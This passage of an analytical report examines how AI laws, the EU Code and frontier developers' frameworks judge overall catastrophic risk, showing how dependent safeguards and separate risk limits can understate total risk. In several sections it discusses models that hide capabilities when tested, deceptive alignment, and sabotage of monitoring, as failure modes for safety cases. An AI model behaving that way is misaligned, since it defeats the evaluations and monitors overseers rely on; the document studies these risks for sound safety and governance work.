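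*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported on a bipartisan House draft in June. The FRONTIER Act followed on July 23. It covers developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the state laws, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas cover most of what California, New York and Illinois require, but the word "new" makes it somewhat unclear whether the bill would affect existing laws.

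One of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed a different rule in November but has released only a summary. Under her "floor preemption", state laws that protect the public more than the federal act would survive, though somebody would have to decide which laws qualify. Illinois could then presumably keep its audit requirement if the federal one were weaker, and a state could even revive a ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk.

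Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law when Keith (2026) covered the debate on December 2 in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster than Congress.

Under their current laws, California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its whole act, but only if that rule includes independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires.

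### The federal voluntary scheme

The federal government has so far relied on cooperation. An executive order of June 2, 2026 created a program in which companies can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. The order expressly bars its use to create a licensing or preclearance requirement, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Mondaq also suggests that companies may find it hard to refuse, because refusing could damage their reputations and draw national security scrutiny.

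A classified benchmark determines which models the program covers. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* names the three agencies building it: the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Like a threshold in a company's framework, a capability score that brings a model into the program shows that the model deserves a closer look, but doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable after that. The administration finalized the detailed testing framework in August. As of September it had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the framework contains a standard for acceptable risk.

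In late September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia and other companies signed another voluntary agreement with the president. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Like the Illinois audit, the outside evaluation covers whether the company's controls work as intended, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The agreement doesn't set a common testing method.

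Companies choose their own evaluators under this agreement, don't have to publish the findings, and face no stated penalty for breaking it, as Business Today's *Trump's AI push* notes. State law could still penalize a company for misreporting the findings. If a large developer tells the public that its outside evaluator found its safeguards working, it is making a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can already sue if that statement is materially false.

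## Why do separate acceptable findings not add up to an acceptable whole?

A model can be acceptable on each risk and still be too dangerous overall, because several small chances of catastrophe add up to a larger one. Developers can also underestimate a single risk, because safeguards that look separate may fail for the same reason. None of the rules requires developers to calculate either effect. The calculations are short, but they require numerical estimates and some idea of how the risks, or the safeguards, depend on each other.

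### Combining across risks

Suppose the developer of Heron 2, the invented model from earlier, estimates that each of the EU Code's four specified risks has a 0.5% chance of leading to a catastrophe in a given year, and that the company's limit for each risk is 1%. All four risks pass.

If a catastrophe of one kind doesn't change the chance of the others, the chance of a year with no catastrophe is 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995, or 98.015%. That leaves a 1.985% chance of at least one, almost twice the limit for any single risk.

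The risks may not be independent. If no two of the catastrophes could happen in the same year, the total would be 2%. If all four always happened together, it would be 0.5%. For any number of risks with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the total lies between these limits:

largest of p₁, …, pₙ ≤ chance of at least one ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ

(The upper limit cannot exceed 100%.) Statisticians call these Fréchet bounds, and *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses them to calculate how much confidence a safety argument deserves.

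A company can calculate both bounds without knowing how its risks interact. Counting one scenario under two risks only makes the sum too high, so the upper bound still holds. Leaving out a risk is worse, because the sum may then be too low to be an upper bound.

When a company only checks each risk against a separate limit, the result also depends on how it divides the risks. Suppose Heron 2 had a 1.8% chance of contributing to a catastrophic cyberattack, which is over the limit. If the company split this risk into attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, at 0.6% each, all three would pass with no change to the model. The Code would still require a judgment on cyber offence as a whole, but it has no such protection for risks that the company identifies and defines itself. Splitting a risk doesn't help a company meet a limit it has set on total risk.

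### Adding up expected harm

Expected harm is easier to combine than probability. It is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. If each of the four catastrophes would cost €10 billion, each has an expected cost of €50 million a year, and together they have an expected cost of €200 million. This total is the same however the risks depend on each other:

| How the four catastrophes are related | Chance of at least one | Chance of all four | Expected cost |
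|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same year | 2% | 0 | €200 million |
| Independent | 1.985% | About 1 in 1.6 billion | €200 million |
| Always together | 0.5% | 0.5% | €200 million |

Expected cost therefore does not reflect a difference that may matter a great deal. A country might recover from one €10 billion disaster but not from four at once, and only the case in the last row carries a serious chance of four at once.

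The calculation also assumes that the losses can be added. An outbreak during a cyberattack on hospitals would probably kill more people than the two events would if they happened separately. Two attacks that destroyed the same power station would do less damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Adding losses also requires a common unit, which the company may not have.

### Why word scores don't add

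The Code allows ratings in words, but these can't be added. A risk matrix is a table that turns a probability rating and a severity rating into an overall level such as "moderate", and these levels can't be added either.

Replacing the words with numbers doesn't fix this, because the levels only rank risks. Suppose Model A has three risks at level 2, while Model B has one at level 3 and two at level 1. If the company scores the levels as 1, 2 and 3, Model A gets 6 and Model B gets 5, so Model A looks worse. If it scores them as 1, 10 and 100, Model A gets 30 and Model B gets 102, so Model B looks much worse. Both scorings keep the levels in order, so the company can't choose between them without estimating how large the risks are.

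Risk matrices can mislead even before anyone adds up the results. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. One reason is that very different risks can get the same rating. Suppose "unlikely" means a yearly chance of 0.1% to 1%, and "high" severity means a loss of €100 million to €1 billion. Two risks that both get these ratings could have expected losses of €100,000 and €10 million a year.

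A matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the next probability band, "possible", starts at 1%:

- **Risk A** has a 1.1% chance of a €110 million loss. Its ratings are "possible" and "high", and its expected cost is €1.2 million.
- **Risk B** has a 0.9% chance of a €900 million loss. Its ratings are "unlikely" and "high", and its expected cost is €8.1 million.

A matrix would normally rank Risk A at least as high as Risk B, although Risk A's expected cost is less than a sixth of Risk B's. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats a similar example from Cox about environmental hazards, including a fuel leak.

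Cox found that risk matrices can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than chance, when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe. AI harms could plausibly fit this pattern, with minor misuse common and mass casualties rare. This doesn't mean that every matrix will perform so badly. Cox recommended using them cautiously and explaining the judgments behind them rather than abandoning them.

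A company that prefers to rate risks in words can still combine the ratings roughly if it gives each word a numerical range. If "unlikely" means 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one of four "unlikely" catastrophes is between 0.1% and 4%. The ratings alone therefore can't support a claim that the overall chance is below 1%.

### Combining within a risk

Safeguards that back each other up are less reliable when they tend to fail together. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives the example of two steps in an AI security agent, each of which fails 5% of the time. If the failures were independent, at least one step would fail 9.75% of the time and both would fail 0.25% of the time. With the correlation the researchers measured, these figures are 8.33% and 1.67%. The correlation makes the agent slightly more reliable if it needs both steps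 to work, but if each step is a backup for the other, the pair is almost seven times as likely to fail.

The legs of a safety argument are meant to be backups. For loss of control, Heron 2's developer might argue that the model can't evade oversight, that monitoring would stop it if it could, and that it has no tendency to try. In this simplified case, harm requires all three legs to fail. If each has a 0.1 probability of failing (again an invented figure), the result depends on what the company assumes about dependence:

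| Assumption | Probability that all three legs fail |
|---|---|
| The legs are independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 |
| Once one leg has failed, the second fails half the time; once both have failed, so does the third | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 |
| Dependence is unknown | Anything up to 0.1 |

The probability that all three legs fail is at most the failure probability of the strongest leg, because they can't all fail unless that leg does. Without evidence about how the legs' failures depend on each other, the company can't claim that three legs are better than the strongest one alone.

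Overlooking dependence within a risk can therefore cause a larger error than overlooking the total across risks. With four equal risks, the total is at most four times any one of them. With three legs, an unjustified assumption of independence can make the risk look 100 times smaller than it is, and the gap grows with every leg. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. The probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 0.1 if they always fail together.

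### Why legs fail together

A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could weaken all three parts of the loss-of-control argument. It might hide its abilities in the capability evaluation, behave well in the propensity evaluation, and hold back its best evasion methods when the company tests the monitoring. The company would then have three results that looked acceptable but were wrong for the same reason.

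Other shared causes of failure are more ordinary, such as theft of the weights, a disguised question that gets past both the refusal training and the filter, or one overworked team that designed all the tests.

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven techniques for making AI systems safe. One was deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developer's goals until it no longer needs to. They concluded that it could defeat at least four of the seven, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. The cheapest techniques shared almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai reasoned about how each technique works and ran no experiments, and they call the analysis exploratory.

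*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured dependence directly in systems that check an AI agent's actions before they run, to catch steps such as deleting a company's database. It compared AI judges, which read each proposed action and decide whether to allow it, with a layer of 174 fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text. The checks should have blocked 560 of the 1,119 actions in the test.

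Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their mistakes were independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both. In fact 5.2% did, so when one judge missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but when they were paired with one of these judges, only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their mistakes were independent. A less accurate safeguard that works differently can therefore be a better backup than a more accurate one of the same kind.

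Yang also found that improving one layer may not improve the whole. Adding another set of rules reduced the rule layer's misses by 20% but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

Fixed rules and AI judges were not always independent in this study. On one outside set of actions, where every layer missed most of the dangerous ones, the pairs of rules and judges were only about midway between independence and complete dependence. The study also didn't include attackers who adapt to the safeguards, and such attackers would look for the actions that every layer misses. Because the study tested agents' actions, its results are more relevant to monitoring for loss of control than to biological risk. Still, they show that a company shouldn't multiply the failure rates of similar safeguards without checking whether they fail independently.

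### How much a second leg is worth

Safety engineers studied this problem long before frontier AI. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, used a two-legged argument, in which two lines of reasoning support the same claim, for the software in the reactor's main protection system. But there was little theory about how much confidence a second leg should add. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) tried to supply it in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*.

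Each leg of a safety argument combines evidence and assumptions. For example, if a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without failing, engineers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, assuming the tests resemble real use. If they are only 99% sure of that assumption, their doubt about the system roughly doubles, from 1% to 2%. More tests of the same kind can't remove the added doubt, but a second leg with different assumptions might.

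In their main numerical example, each leg gives 90% confidence if its assumption is true, and each assumption has a 10% chance of being false. The benefit of the second leg depends on how often both assumptions are false together:

| Argument | Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One leg | – | 81% |
| Two legs, completely dependent | 10% | 81% |
| Two legs, partly dependent | 5% | 85.5% |
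| Two legs, same chance as under independence | 1% | 89.1% |

The figures can't exceed 90% because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously assumed that two sound legs of an argument give no more confidence than one. The second leg only protects against a false assumption in the first.

Two legs of an argument can raise confidence more when they use different kinds of evidence. In another example from the same paper, a statistical test gives 81% confidence and a mathematical proof gives 90%. Together they give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent. Even these legs are connected, however, because a failure during testing could refute the proof.

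Bloomfield and Littlewood thought that independence would rarely be believable. If engineers discover that one assumption is false, they learn that they understand the system less well than they thought, so they should become less sure of the other. Similarly, a developer that discovers its biology test badly underestimated a model should also trust its filter tests less, even if a different team ran them. A company could design a second leg to avoid the weaknesses of the first, but it would need to know those weaknesses well.

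In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright studied an idealized two-legged argument using a Bayesian belief network, a model that specifies which beliefs depend on which and how strongly. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such networks when the connections are complicated. For simpler arguments, they suggest trying several assumptions about dependence to see whether the conclusion changes.

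Overall confidence can change a lot depending on how separate claims combine. In one example, a company has confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 in three claims. If all three must be true, its overall confidence is 0.612 assuming the doubts about them are independent, and could be as low as 0.55 otherwise. If at least one must be true, it is 0.997 assuming independent doubts, but only 0.9 if the doubts overlap completely. A developer that reports "high confidence" in three separate claims hasn't established much about the whole until it explains how they combine.

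### What AI safety cases do about dependence

Published work on safety cases for frontier AI usually identifies the separate parts of an argument clearly but gives less detail on how they connect. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It examines one claim from an argument that a model wouldn't create unacceptable cyber risk. The claim is that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The company would have to detect the attack within one day, update its safety case within the next five, and shut the model down within one more.

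All of these steps have to work, so none is a backup for another. The steps and their supporting assumptions make seven components, and Barrett and colleagues calculated that the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in the result. They doubted that a company could achieve this in practice, and the fragment was only a small part of the whole argument. Using illustrative figures for the components, they calculated an overall confidence of about 20% if the components were independent, and zero by the most cautious method.

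Barrett and colleagues recognized that the steps weren't independent, since the same budget, staff and research might support all of them. They also pointed out that the method perversely tends to give more thorough safety cases lower scores, because they have more components. Bloomfield and Rushby later reexamined the example and found that the company could correctly multiply its estimates without assuming independence, because each estimate was already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Making each claim conditional on the earlier steps is a practical way to handle dependence, at least where the steps happen in order.

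Other work leaves it to the people writing the safety case to connect the separate findings. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a template in which each layer of protection meets its own acceptance criteria "independently". The template's conclusion, that the layers together ensure the system's safety, needs its own evidence. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure for the whole safety argument that links arguments about ethics, the wider system and the model. Such a structure could help a company find assumptions that several arguments share, but the company would still have to judge how much those assumptions matter.

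The same gap appears across risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives an example in which a company argues that it has sufficiently controlled two hazards, dangerous weapons-related output and deceptive alignment, and concludes that the system won't lead to a catastrophe. The example includes a check that the list of hazards is complete, but it doesn't add up the risk that remains from each. It was meant to show how to manage hazards throughout a model's life, so the omission is less a mistake than a sign of how naturally people assume that if each risk is acceptable, the overall risk is too.

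When the arguments for a model's safety aren't independent, a company can also leave out a doubtful one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes earlier work by Balesni and colleagues that assumes the AI is misaligned instead of arguing that it has good intentions, an argument a deceptive model could easily undermine. But the remaining arguments, that the model can't cause harm and that controls would stop it, may still depend on tests that the same model could defeat.

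In 2024, companies' own frameworks had hardly begun to address these questions. None of the corporate or national frameworks examined in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) mentioned the standard engineering practices of diversity (using different kinds of protection) or defense in depth (using several layers of protection).

### How a safety margin can miss the total

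The Code requires a safety margin for each risk, but a developer can include generous margins and still have none for the whole model. If Heron 2's developer adds 0.4 percentage points to each of its four estimates to allow for error, each rises from 0.5% to 0.9%, still below the 1% limit.

Now suppose the company would accept at most a 2% yearly chance of any catastrophe. Its original estimates add up to 2%, which leaves no room for error. The allowance needed depends on whether the errors are related, as it did for Heron 2's biology score. If they are independent, the allowance is √(4 × 0.4²) = 0.8 points, for a total of 2.8%. If the model held back in every test, all four estimates are probably too low, and the company should add the full 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 points, for a total of 3.6%. Either way, the model exceeds the overall limit even though it passed each of the four tests with a margin.

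Separate margins can also fail to cover errors that arise only in combination. The biology team may have allowed for a weak filter and the cyber team for a stolen password, without either considering an attacker who uses a stolen password to get past the filter and then attacks a laboratory.

A company can avoid much of this by first setting the total risk it will accept, then dividing that total among the individual risks. If it will accept a 1% chance overall, it could allow 0.25% for each of four risks, including the margins. The total is then at most 1% by the upper Fréchet bound, however the risks depend on each other, as long as the estimates are right and the list of risks is complete. The shares don't have to be equal, and a careful company would reserve some of the total for risks it hasn't thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby noted in 2024 that everyday problems, such as a faulty update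 to a worldwide service, also count toward the total, which leaves less for the AI itself. Their 2025 report applies similar reasoning to minor doubts within a safety case, of which "10 might be OK, but not 100".

A budget like this can be too strict. Heron 2, at 0.5% for each risk, would fail it even if all four catastrophes would nearly always happen together and the true total were close to 0.5%. The company could still argue that the risks coincide, for example by showing that almost all of the danger comes from theft of the weights, but it would have to provide evidence instead of relying on an unstated assumption.

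## How do developers make the overall judgment in practice?

Developers mostly compare each kind of danger with its own thresholds, then rely on executives or a committee to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's public framework has no step for considering the dangers together. Anthropic promises to assess overall risk, but for all its public models at once, and a bad result doesn't oblige it to stop. A template by METR, the nonprofit evaluator, is the nearest thing to a standard text for the EU Code, and it leaves the method for judging overall risk to the developer.

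### A template with a gap in it

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the nonprofit METR, is a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter. METR put it in the public domain, so any company may copy it. A revision in November 2025 added California's requirements. METR doesn't recommend the framework and states that it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

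The section "Risk acceptance determination" starts with the evidence the developer will use, including test results, risk modeling, the probability and severity of harm, monitoring after release, regulatory standards and safety margins. The developer then assesses how robust the safeguards are and where the model falls in its risk tiers, given the model's current and expected capabilities. The developer doesn't proceed if "individual or overall systemic risks" are unacceptable or may soon be.

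Under this wording, a model can fail on overall risk even if it passes on every separate risk. METR therefore seems to share the whole-model reading of Measure 4.1. In a drafting note, it tells developers that the Code does not prescribe a particular way to judge overall risk but does require them to "pre-define some process for doing so".

METR doesn't supply that process. The one example it gives is a quoted suggestion from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that organizations multiply or otherwise combine a risk's impact and likelihood. That gives an expected loss for only a single risk. The company would still have to add the expected losses from its other risks and decide how large a total to accept.

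The August 2025 edition had two more examples, which METR later dropped. One was a limit on the probability of an outcome, such as a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The other was a list of severe outcomes to avoid. These were arguably more useful than the NIST formula, because a company that sorts its risks by outcome can count a blackout once, whether a criminal caused it with the model's help or the model acted alone. The company would still need a way to combine the risks of different outcomes, such as a blackout and an epidemic.

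The developer of Heron 2, the invented model from earlier sections, could add its own limit on overall risk to the template, such as a 1% yearly chance of any catastrophe. If it copied the template unchanged, it would promise to stop when the overall risk is unacceptable but have no way to tell when that is.

METR also asks the developer to say whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision. It leaves the risk tier for harmful manipulation blank, although the Code requires one.

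### Links between risks in METR's tiers

The tiers in METR's template give developers a practical way to connect risks without estimating probabilities. One tier covers sabotage, in which a model secretly undermines its developer's safety work, for example by subverting the monitoring or planting hidden objectives in the next model. In the November edition, a model reaches this tier if it shows any one of several signs, such as extreme ability in a narrow field like cybersecurity or persuasion.

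A finding by the cyber team can therefore trigger safeguards against loss of control, such as automated monitoring of the model's reasoning and tight limits on what it can access. METR's reason is that a model that undermined safety systems inside the company would disrupt how the company manages every other risk. A developer could write more rules like this one, such as requiring a new test of the biology filter whenever the model improves sharply at finding software flaws.

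METR also offers a common test for biology. It presumes that a model has reached the tier if it performs about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, unless better evidence shows otherwise. The developers of those three models had decided, as a precaution, that the models might have reached an equivalent threshold. Companies that adopted this test would at least measure the same thing, but any mistake in those three decisions would affect all their results.

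Even a precisely defined tier can change within months. In August 2025, METR's tier for automating AI research began when a model could complete, half the time, machine learning projects that take experts at least 8 hours, and by November the figure was 40 hours. A model that could manage 20-hour projects would have reached the tier in August but not in November, unless it also more than doubled the speed of researchers, which qualifies a model under both editions. The November edition also requires stronger protection of the weights at this tier, so the change wasn't simply a relaxation. Still, a company's finding can depend heavily on which edition of its criteria was in force.

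### How OpenAI reaches a decision

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the company's framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which it described in announcing the new document as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

Before deployment, the decision goes roughly like this:

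1. OpenAI runs tests that it can repeat cheaply on many models, and compares the scores with levels it set beforehand. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached a new tier, but a high score doesn't prove that it has.
2. It looks at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, expert advice and more expensive tests by outsiders.
3. It decides whether the model has reached the threshold, using "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".
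4. It considers the residual risk, given the safeguards in place and a safety margin.
5. If the residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, it writes down why, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail.

The "holistic" judgment in step 3 combines different kinds of evidence about a single threshold, so it stays within one risk. In step 4, OpenAI reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category". No step combines the risks of cyber offence, CBRN weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

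To reach tier 2 for loss of control in OpenAI's framework, a model must roughly match a human expert on long, complex tasks and be able to reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Such a model could also hide its knowledge in the biology and cyber tests. OpenAI can take this into account, because the evidence it weighs includes how robust its tests are. But its public framework doesn't require it to reopen the biology finding when the loss-of-control finding gets worse.

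OpenAI says it treats a model's results in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. These precautions help it avoid underestimating individual dangers, but they don't determine how much total danger is acceptable.

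### What OpenAI's tiers leave open

OpenAI has three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN weapons and loss of control, and describes all of them in words. For example, a model reaches tier 2 for CBRN if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Tier 3 covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once connected to the right equipment, complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

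The public text doesn't give the test scores that matter in step 1, list the safeguards each tier requires, or define an acceptable level of residual risk. An outsider with only Heron 2's test results and OpenAI's public framework couldn't work out whether OpenAI would release such a model.

OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says it estimates probability and severity only for the other three categories. It argues that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are better handled by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand. This argument has some merit, but monitoring can't inform a decision the company makes before release. Relying on monitoring also leaves OpenAI without one of the four estimates it would need to calculate a total.

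The fuller framework behind the public summary may contain a tier for manipulation. If it doesn't, the framework falls short of the Code.

OpenAI may have given its rule against deployment more legal force than it needed to. California requires OpenAI to follow its framework, which rules out deployment while residual risks exceed "acceptable risk levels". The framework applies to the state's catastrophic risks as well as the EU's systemic risks. The attorney general would have a fairly simple case if OpenAI released a model that its own staff had found to exceed those levels, but a much harder one if the staff had never settled on a level.

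### Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose severe risks without additional mitigations.

Google DeepMind writes a safety case for models that reach these levels. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies, the company develops and revises its safeguards, then argues that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. An "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve that argument before the model becomes generally available. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that version 3.0 of its framework, introduced in September 2025, extended these reviews to large internal rollouts of models that reach certain levels.

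A safety case would be a promising place to make an overall judgment. But if the review happens only when a model reaches a level, a model just below every level gets no safety case. Heron 2 could be in that position and go into wide internal use without anyone having to argue that it was safe.

Google DeepMind (2025) described its assessments as "holistic", a word OpenAI also uses. Here it seems to refer to the stages of the work, from identifying risks through analyzing capabilities to "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The company could make such a determination for each danger without making one for the model as a whole.

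frontierrisk reports in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that version 3.1 also merged two risk domains, misalignment and the automation of machine learning research. A merger like this can change the outcome when a company judges each domain separately. If two domains each had a 1% limit, a 1% limit on the merged domain would be stricter. A 2% limit would let one half exceed 1% as long as the total stayed within 2%. Google DeepMind's levels describe capabilities instead of percentages, which makes the effect of its merger harder to judge. frontierrisk thought the update improved the framework overall, but called its new governance section "thin" and criticized its reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

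### xAI's numerical limits

Most companies describe their thresholds in words. METR found that xAI and the coding company Magic put far more weight on quantitative benchmarks than the others did. xAI's August 2025 framework sets a limit of fewer than 1 answer in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares company frameworks with Measure 4.1 of the Code, lists that framework as current in November 2025.

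The company can't easily reinterpret a limit like this after a bad result, and an outsider with access to the model and the questions could check whether the model has crossed it. There is much more room for argument about whether a model has crossed Amazon's threshold, which is that it enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon of mass destruction.

But a numerical score doesn't necessarily measure risk. If a model answers 4% of restricted queries, the chance of a catastrophe could be far below 4% or, with enough determined users, far above it. A score ten times lower wouldn't necessarily mean ten times less risk, because a single reliable way around the refusals might be enough for a catastrophe. xAI could pass or fail a model on several such scores, but it couldn't add a refusal score to a cyber score to get the model's overall risk.

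### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

In early 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed one of the capability thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It determined that the model had not, but wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A company in this position can treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and apply the stricter safeguards. OpenAI says it has done this in doubtful cases, and Anthropic did so for biology with Claude Opus 4, according to METR. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic kept the finding that the model was below the threshold and added another argument. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable. It published an external version of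 the Opus 4.6 report together with its decision.

The case for safety then rested on a finding that the model probably lacked the capability and on a direct assessment of the danger that it would sabotage the company's work. Using both is better than relying on the capability finding alone, which Anthropic itself considered too subjective. How much better depends on whether both share a weakness, for example if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

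Anthropic's earlier pilot report on sabotage, from summer 2025, shows the kind of reasoning involved. In passages that METR quotes, Anthropic wrote that a simple automated monitor would probably catch most of the failures it had considered. If the monitor could also stop the model, the risk might fall by "more than an order of magnitude" (more than tenfold). Such an estimate helps developers choose safeguards, but it isn't enough for an acceptance determination. A tenfold reduction could take the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, or from 0.05% to 0.005%, and a company with a limit of 0.1% would accept only the second result.

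A sabotage report also covers only one kind of harm. To judge the model's overall risk, a reader who found the report completely convincing would still need the company's findings on biological risks and cyberattacks, and a way to combine the three.

### Anthropic's reports on overall risk

Anthropic's current policy comes closer to an overall judgment. Anthropic replaced its threshold pledge with Risk Reports, which assess overall risk and are due every 3 to 6 months. According to Williams and Freund, each report covers all publicly deployed models, plus any internal model that Anthropic thinks could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

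Measure 4.1 of the Code calls for judging the overall risk of a particular model, whereas Anthropic's reports assess its models as a group. Assessing the group makes sense because an attacker blocked by one model can try another, and several small models may together do more harm than any one of them. But a group assessment may not settle whether the newest model is acceptable. If Anthropic's models together created a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and the newest accounted for 0.7 percentage points of it, the total alone wouldn't show that withdrawing that model would remove most of the risk.

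The timing also differs, because a developer has to decide on a new model when it is ready for release, while a report comes out every few months. The developer could solve this by updating its total before each release, as a bank checks its total exposure before making another large loan.

The commentator thezvi lists what the reports should contain in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, including threat models, evidence, safeguards, risk analyses and reviews of past decisions. The reviews could be especially valuable because they can check the company's judgment in a way that its tests before release cannot. For example, if Anthropic predicted in one report that attackers would rarely get past a filter, it could compare that prediction with what happened and adjust its next estimate.

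### Who makes the decision

The published frameworks differ in how clearly they name a decision-maker. The table compares them with METR's template.

| Framework | Wording on the decision | Who decides | Are the risks considered together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's template (November 2025) | "structured decision-making process" | Risk oversight function, after internal and outside reviews | Yes, as a separate reason to stop, but with no method |
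| OpenAI (May 2026) | "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" | Not named; the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations | No step for it |
| Anthropic (2025 and 2026) | "more subjective than we would like" (on Opus 4.6) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | Yes, in periodic reports on its models as a group |
| Google DeepMind (2025 and 2026) | "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" | "appropriate corporate governance body" | Calls its assessments "holistic", with no published total |

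OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, makes recommendations on proposed deployments. In the EU, the legal provider of OpenAI's models is its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited, so that company's board oversees systemic risk there. The new framework identifies the legally responsible company but not the person who can stop a release. For details of how it governs deployment, OpenAI refers readers to an appendix of its separate Preparedness Framework.

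The Code requires signatories to be clearer than this in their full frameworks. Measure 8.1 divides the work into four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission thought these duties most needed clarification, so it published a report on them in October 2026, with a checklist for companies. Companies must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

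None of the four responsibilities specifically covers combining risks. If one executive is responsible for biological risk and another for cyber offence, each can truthfully report that their own risk is acceptable, and nobody has to ask whether the combined risk is acceptable. The body responsible for oversight is the natural one to ask, since it sees all the findings.

METR's template would make this easier. Before the oversight body decides, internal and outside teams review the proposed decision and the evidence behind it. These reviewers get at least as much information, staff and time as the people who tested the model. The oversight body can then ask for more tests or safeguards. A company using this procedure could add overall risk to the reviewers' questions, so that it would have to defend its view of the total risk even when the decision was based mostly on judgment.

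### What the public versions can't show

The AI Office receives signatories' full Model Reports, while the public gets summaries, and under the Code only where they are necessary.

This makes it risky to draw conclusions from what a public document omits. OpenAI may have a written rule for overall risk in the framework it shows the AI Office, since Measure 4.1 requires it to describe one. The missing manipulation tier could be there too. Public documents are better evidence of what companies are willing to be held to than of what rules they have, and a rule for overall risk would be among the most ambitious promises a company could publish.

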